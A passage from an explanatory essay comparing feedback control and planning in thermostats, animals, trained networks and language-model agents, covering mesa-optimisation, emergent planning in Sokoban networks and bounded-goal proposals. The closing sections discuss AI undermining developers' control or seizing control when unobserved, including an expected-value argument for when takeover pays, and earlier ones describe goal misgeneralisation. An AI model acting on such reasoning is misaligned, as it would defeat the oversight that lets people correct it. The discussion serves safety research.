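| Rat pressing a lever after brief training | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Rat pressing a lever from habit | No | Yes, after fresh experience | No |

The thermostat can't learn, but it responds to a new target at once, whereas the rat with a habit learns without responding immediately. Neither is simply higher than the other. Ranking them would require deciding how much weight to give learning relative to an immediate response, as with warmth and damp in the cellar, and nothing about the thermostat or the rat determines that weight.

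A few additions come in a fixed order. Planning, for example, requires a world model. But a planner doesn't have to be able to learn. A heating controller that used a fixed factory formula to compare its options would have the Popperian ability to evaluate actions before taking them, without the Skinnerian ability to learn from their results.

Levin avoids the problem by measuring only how best to change a system's behaviour, but this puts a single animal in several places on his scale. For example, an infection can raise a dog's body temperature set point, and its owner can train the dog with biscuits. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, calls his types "qualitatively distinct" architectures on the evolutionary line to humans, and does not claim that they form a continuous scale. That line leaves out crows and parrots, which, in a passage that emptywheel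 quotes, he says almost certainly evolved similar executive control separately.

It may be better to rank actions, rather than animals, on the scale from reflex to the pursuit of an outcome. Tomasello observes that an animal on a single foraging trip is satisfying its hunger, searching for prey, going to a particular place and moving its limbs, and that it controls some of these more than others. A rat could choose where to go based on how much it currently values the food there, while its leg movements are controlled by the kind of loop that made Hershberger's chicks run after the cup.

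## Feedback control and planning in trained neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network does well at some task, so nobody writes the rule it follows, as an engineer does for a thermostat. The result may be a learned controller, meaning a feedback controller that arose through training or evolution, or it may be a planner. Because the two can behave alike, researchers have begun to examine the inner workings of networks to tell which one a network is.

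### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. A selection process scores many candidates and keeps a good one. Only the final choice matters, so trying a bad candidate wastes only time. A control process acts in the world once, step by step. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

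The heated house can involve both selection and control. Suppose an engineer simulates 50 values of the gain and installs a thermostat with the one that works best. This is selection, because she can discard the other 49 without affecting the temperature of the house. The thermostat itself is a controller, because it acts on the real house and can't rerun a night with a different setting.

Training a network is also a selection process, and Demski asked what it selects. He was replying to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for the case where a trained network is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside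 it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because it doesn't search for anything.

Demski agrees about the bottle cap but objects that the definition also excludes much more capable things. He describes plants as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated goals although no part of them seems to represent a target. A guided missile may have a simple world model that tracks its target and still calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. A chess program does search, but it is also a controller, because it can't take back a move in a real game. Putting a selection process inside a controller is the best way we know to make it powerful. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before they include such a process. If so, a network could pursue a harmful goal without internal search, and a check that looked only for search would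 miss it.

The line between selection and control is blurred. A gambler facing several slot machines can try any of them at any time, as in selection, but she wins or loses real money with each try, so Demski counts her problem as one of control. He also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Calling something a selection process describes what happens inside it, whereas one can judge a controller entirely by its results.

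### Steering round a wall without a search

A small example shows how far a network can get without searching. In a room of five by five squares, an agent starts in the middle of the left-hand side, and its target is in the middle of the right-hand side. A wall fills the middle three squares of the central column, leaving a gap at the top and bottom. An agent that always moves straight towards the target takes one step and then gets stuck against the wall.

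Suppose that training leaves a network with one arrow for each of the 21 other free squares. From the agent's starting square, the arrows lead through the top gap to the target in eight moves. If someone moves the agent to another of these squares, the arrow there still points the right way. The network can therefore steer the agent to the target from any of the 21 squares, even after a disturbance, without ever comparing two routes.

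If someone blocks the top gap, the agent still follows its arrows there and keeps pushing against the new wall. An agent that searched would compare the routes on the changed map and take the bottom gap, also in eight moves. Blocking the gap therefore distinguishes the two agents in this room. In practice, researchers train networks on huge numbers of different rooms, and a network may learn arrows that depend on the whole picture of the room and still work with most new walls. Succeeding in a changed room is then much weaker evidence that the network searches.

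### A target that researchers could move

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) identifies part of what sets the target in a network that navigates mazes. Another group had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights, to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner. When the experimenters later put cheese anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a network competently pursues a goal that its trainers didn't intend.

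Mini and colleagues first tested what determined whether the network went to the cheese or the corner, using about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some square. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time, and a formula based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the routes split mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. A planner comparing routes should use the number of steps, since a wall can make nearby cheese a long walk away. The network seems to respond partly to the cheese being close in a straight line, as a simple controller might.

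Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it calculates while it processes a picture. About halfway through, these form 128 grids of 16 by 16, or 32,768 numbers. Eleven of the grids had high values where the cheese was. To find out whether the network uses these eleven grids, they replaced the values in them with values from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place.

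Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the network to a different part of the maze, past the real cheese. This is rather like turning a thermostat's dial. The result suggests that the network represents where to go separately from how to get there.

Editing these grids gives only poor control over where the network goes, though. Mini and colleagues scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network would make the right move at each step towards it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At a score of 0.647, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers hadn't found.

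The experiments showed that the network had an internal marker for the cheese, but gave no evidence that it searched for a route. A network that only chose a direction at each position based on that marker would have responded to the edits in the same way.

### Plans in a network without a planner

Better evidence of a search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well even though they gave it no separate component for predicting the results of moves, a design researchers call model-free. The network passes information through its layers several times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next. It solves more puzzles when it has to stand still for a few moves at the start, which looks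 like thinking ahead. But this evidence is only behavioural, and a complicated set of rules might have produced the same behaviour.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans themselves. They trained a network of this type on 250 million moves, on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's activations at a square which way the network would later push a box off that square, if at all. Other probes predicted from which side the player would step onto the square. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

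A network could contain such information without using it, so Bush and colleagues tested whether altering the information changed what the network did. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the squares on the short route, and they also added the pattern for the correct first step on the long route. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they altered. The same method succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases for the route of a box. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in about 30 per cent of cases for the player's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's.

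Another experiment suggests that the network works its plans out step by step. The player stands next to a box that it could push straight onto a target, but doing so would seal off a corridor with another box and target at the far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps of standing still when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this delay if the plan spread backwards from the far end of the corridor, since it would take longer to reach the entrance of a longer one, but not if the network used a stored set of arrows.

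Bush and colleagues also added and removed walls in the middle of a game. In their examples, the network planned a new route when a wall blocked the old one. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network sometimes kept its old plan. They suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They studied a closely related network, trained for two billion steps on ten-by-ten boards. Its memory consists of 96 grids, 59 of which hold pieces of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "push right" grid means that the network will push a box on that square to the right.

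The network first marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets. Its weights then copy each mark to the next square, so that paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A path that runs into a wall picks up a negative value there, which spreads back along the path and erases it. If two paths would push a box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory held in the 59 path grids at a single step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

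This is planning in a modest sense. The weights that extend a path contain part of a world model, since they encode where each push would move a box, and the network compares alternative paths before it acts, though crudely. The network lost 0.1 points for each move in training, so it should prefer short routes, and it usually does. But like the cellar's dehumidifier, it acts on a preference that no part of it stores, and the values on a path don't record its length. The shorter path tends to win because it joins up first. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave a longer path a head start, the network took the longer one.

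Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser and point out that no examples existed when Hubinger and colleagues proposed the idea. There is strong evidence that the network performs a search, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, as the original definition required, because the same activations serve as both the plan and the measure of the plan's quality. In Demski's terms, the network is a controller with a selection process inside it, since it plays each level only once but tries out paths before it moves.

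It is also unclear how far the result extends. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four more networks they trained separately, but all had the same design and played the same game. They can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Sokoban suits this kind of search unusually well, because the boxes and targets mark where a path should start and end. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

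### Which comes first in training

If feedback control develops before planning, a copy of such a network saved early in training should be able to correct simple errors but not yet plan ahead. Two studies are relevant, though neither was designed to test this.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 levels it solved when given extra time to compute. The two measures rose together. This supports the claim that the plans cause the benefit from extra time, but it doesn't show what the network could do before it had plans.

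Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the weights that let one path suppress another. They compared the average weight that connects a direction to itself, which should be positive, with the average weight that connects it to other directions, which should be negative:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 million and 19 million steps, when the network had completed less than 1 per cent of its training. It equals +1 whenever the first weight is positive and the second negative, however small, so weights of 0.001 and −0.001 score the same as the final weights of about 0.5 and −0.2. The rise shows when the weights acquired the right signs, but they may not have been large enough to determine which of the competing paths prevailed until much later, so it does not establish that planning emerged this early.

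There is little direct evidence on whether feedback control or planning develops first. Researchers could get more by running two tests on each copy of the network saved during training. The first would move the player to another square partway through an easy level, where a simple rule is enough to get back on course. The second would use the levels with the corridor, which require looking ahead. If copies passed the first test after 5 million moves of training but the second only after 15 million, feedback control would have come first in that network.

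Evolved controllers provide indirect evidence, because they show how little a network needs to steer. *Adaptive Chemotaxis for improved Contour Tracking using Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) recounts how Izquierdo and Lockery used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connection strengths in a model of how a nematode curves towards a smell or taste. *A neural circuit for navigation inspired by C. elegans Chemotaxis* (2014) describes evolved networks with just one pair of motor neurons and one pair of sensory neurons, one responding to rises in concentration and the other to falls. Many different networks developed gradual steering, although the researchers didn't specifically reward it.

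A later model, in *Information flow through a model of the C. elegans klinotaxis circuit* (2015), used connections found in the real worm, from its main salt-sensing neurons to its neck motor neurons. The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but gives almost no information about the strength of a connection or whether it excites or inhibits, so an optimisation process set these values. The model worm steered with both sharper and milder head sweeps, which experimenters have also observed in living worms.

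These models make it plausible that training would find feedback control first, since a four-neuron solution is presumably easier to find than one that extends and compares paths. But these networks were too small to contain a planner, so we can't tell from them which a larger network would learn first. The variety of evolved networks is also a reason for caution about the worm, because a model can reproduce its steering with a different mechanism.

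### Language models in a loop

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If it answers a single question and stops, it gets no feedback on whether the answer worked. Tomasello holds that agency requires a feedback loop. If he is right, a language model answering a single question lacks the goal-directed architecture that a lizard has, however fluent the model is. He suggests that AI models could become more human-like if researchers studied how agency evolved in animals.

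Developers now run language models in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, and a program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next command. Suppose a developer instructs a model to keep a house at 20 °C and lets it read the thermometer and set the heater every ten minutes. The instruction supplies the set point, the thermometer supplies the measurement, and the model's command depends on the difference. If someone brought in a fan heater, a competent model would turn the main heater down, so the system would pass Powers's test for a controlled variable.

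Unlike a wall thermostat, the model might also adapt to a change in how the heater works. If the temperature fell after every burst of heating, the model could infer that someone had reversed the heater and change its commands. It would adapt within a single run even though its weights, like those of the policies Kenton and colleagues discuss, no longer change.

The objection that the loop belongs to the surrounding program and the goal to the user applies equally to a thermostat. A more serious objection is that a closed loop achieves little if the model uses the feedback poorly. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over extended periods. It argues that combining modules for perception, planning and action won't by itself produce robust goal-directed behaviour, because animals also balance many competing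 objectives over long periods. Unlike Tomasello, it counts the nematode's navigation as purposeful.

Studies of AI agents from 2026 show that models use feedback, but unevenly. In *BixBench3* (2026), agents carried out computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study, and a language model labelled what went wrong in each attempt. Two faults were most strongly associated with failure. The worst attempts were about twice as likely as the average attempt to stop too early, and 2.2 times as likely to get stuck repeating the same step. Of the 65 best attempts, one stopped early and none got stuck. An agent that stops early breaks the feedback loop while an error remains. One that keeps repeating a failed step resembles Fabre's first wasp, or a thermostat that keeps a heater running even though it is cooling the room.

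The agents in *InferenceBench* (2026) had two hours to make a language model run faster. In most of the 63 runs that produced no valid result, they chose their software once and made no serious attempt to revisit that choice. They received feedback from the software but seldom used it to reconsider their approach.

In *SimulCost* (2026), models chose settings for physics simulations, and the instructions warned that every attempt added to the cost. Experts who reviewed the models' work found that some changed the settings more or less at random despite the feedback. Some stopped at the first acceptable result and ignored signs that something was wrong with it. Others reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the best one, which raised the total cost.

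Related studies use language models for selection. A program repeatedly asks the model for a candidate solution and returns a score. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found that three models searched greedily and stayed close to their current candidates. This worked when good solutions were so numerous that almost any downhill path led to one. When the best solution was isolated, as in the study's physical tasks, the models did worse than CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm that explores more widely. The models thus approached a selection problem somewhat as a controller would, by making the next small correction.

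*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result from runs of 200 successive attempts. The search stagnated in 22 of 180 runs with language models and in none with conventional algorithms. Among the language models, the number of stagnant runs ranged from 1 in 60 for DeepSeek-V4 to 16 in 60 for Qwen3.5.

In *BixBench3*, the three highest-scoring models received 31 to 51 fault labels each, and the two lowest-scoring received 102 to 117. This variation counts against the view that a language model's architecture makes goal-directed behaviour impossible, since the best attempts should then show the same faults as the rest. But these studies measure success at tasks and don't deliberately disturb a quantity to check whether the agent restores it, so they are only rough evidence about feedback control.

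They also don't show whether a language model plans internally, as the Sokoban network does. Taufeeque and colleagues cite studies that found language models represent words they will write later, for example in poetry, but consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise for a goal. A model can plan in its written output by listing three options, predicting what each would cause and choosing one. Anyone can read this selection process, provided the written comparison actually determines the choice.

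### Goals that a system can satisfy

Some SimulCost models kept searching after they had a good enough result, whereas a thermostat stops heating at 20 °C. Some researchers would like AI systems to have goals with a similar limit. Roland Pihlakas argues for this in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and water within a healthy range. Pihlakas proposes giving an AI several goals of this kind and a penalty that grows with the square of each error, much like the calculation for the cellar.

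Squaring the errors prevents the system from neglecting one need while oversupplying another. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food and 10 of water a day. If its score is the sum of the two, 20 units of food and no water score as well as 10 of each. With squared errors, 10 of each has a penalty of 0, while 20 units of food and no water has a penalty of 200. Squared errors also penalize excess food in itself, whereas a goal with diminishing returns would only give less credit for each extra unit.

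Pihlakas argues that such a system would be safer because it can finish its task. If told to make 100 paperclips, it would make about 100 and then stop. It would also have less reason to resist a change of instructions, since it would expect its set points to change. This argument is plausible for targets that are easy to reach and hold, but less so for targets under threat, as with the father in Byrnes's example.

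Pihlakas acknowledges a related difficulty with targets that are out of reach. If one error is 10 and another is 2, reducing the first by one unit lowers the penalty by 19, while reducing the second by one lowers it by only 3. A system could therefore spend most of its effort on a nearly hopeless goal because that goal remains the furthest from its target. Pihlakas concludes that the system would sometimes have to abandon such a goal. It would also need to avoid switching between goals too often, since an animal that ran back and forth between food and water after every mouthful would get too little of both.

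A language model instructed to pursue a bounded goal won't necessarily keep to it. In 2025, Pihlakas and colleagues tested models in simple simulations where they had to hold quantities near a target over many steps. The models often succeeded at first, but in some long runs they began to push a quantity ever higher and seldom recovered. Since they had managed the task earlier in the same run, they probably hadn't misunderstood the instruction. A thermostat doesn't drift this way, because its set point is a physical feature of the device, whereas a language model has to apply the instruction afresh at every step.

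Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* assumes that training may already have given an AI preferences that nobody intended, and proposes that developers satisfy the easy ones. For example, an AI might want a high score for its work, which developers could very easily give it. The essay compares such preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so societies try to make sure that people can get food honestly. A hungry dog may obey its trainer for food, but it is less reliable when the trainer can't see it and there is other food within reach.

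Under the proposal, developers would find a payment that the AI values as highly as a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most, and give it that payment whenever they don't catch it undermining their control. If the thing it wants most has a value of 1 and getting nothing has a value of 0, the payment is worth 0.99. An AI with no other unintended preferences would then gain by seizing control only if it was more than 99 per cent sure of succeeding. But this assumes that it trusts the developers to pay. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will, cooperation is worth 0.495, and it would gain by seizing control even with a 50 per cent chance of success.

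Developers first have to find out what the AI wants. A Redwood author tried a version of the method on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences. The two trials are very weak evidence either way. The author admits that in the first, the guaranteed payment was at least as good as the gamble, so choosing it would not have shown how much the model wanted either.

Even if the method works, satisfying one preference gives the others more influence. The essay imagines an AI whose motives are 90 per cent easily satisfied preferences and 10 per cent a desire for power. Once the easy preferences are satisfied, the desire for power is nearly all that is left to guide the AI, although it would still risk losing what the developers give it if they caught it. If the remaining motive is a wish to be helpful, the same effect is an advantage. The proposal is therefore most attractive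 when developers already have good reason to think that the AI has no ambitious unintended goals, which is hard to establish.

A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work. Redwood suggests that further training could correct this, but warns that the training might make the AI harder to satisfy. The payment would then have to keep growing, just as a house would need more and more fuel if its thermostat raised the set point by a degree each time the room reached it.
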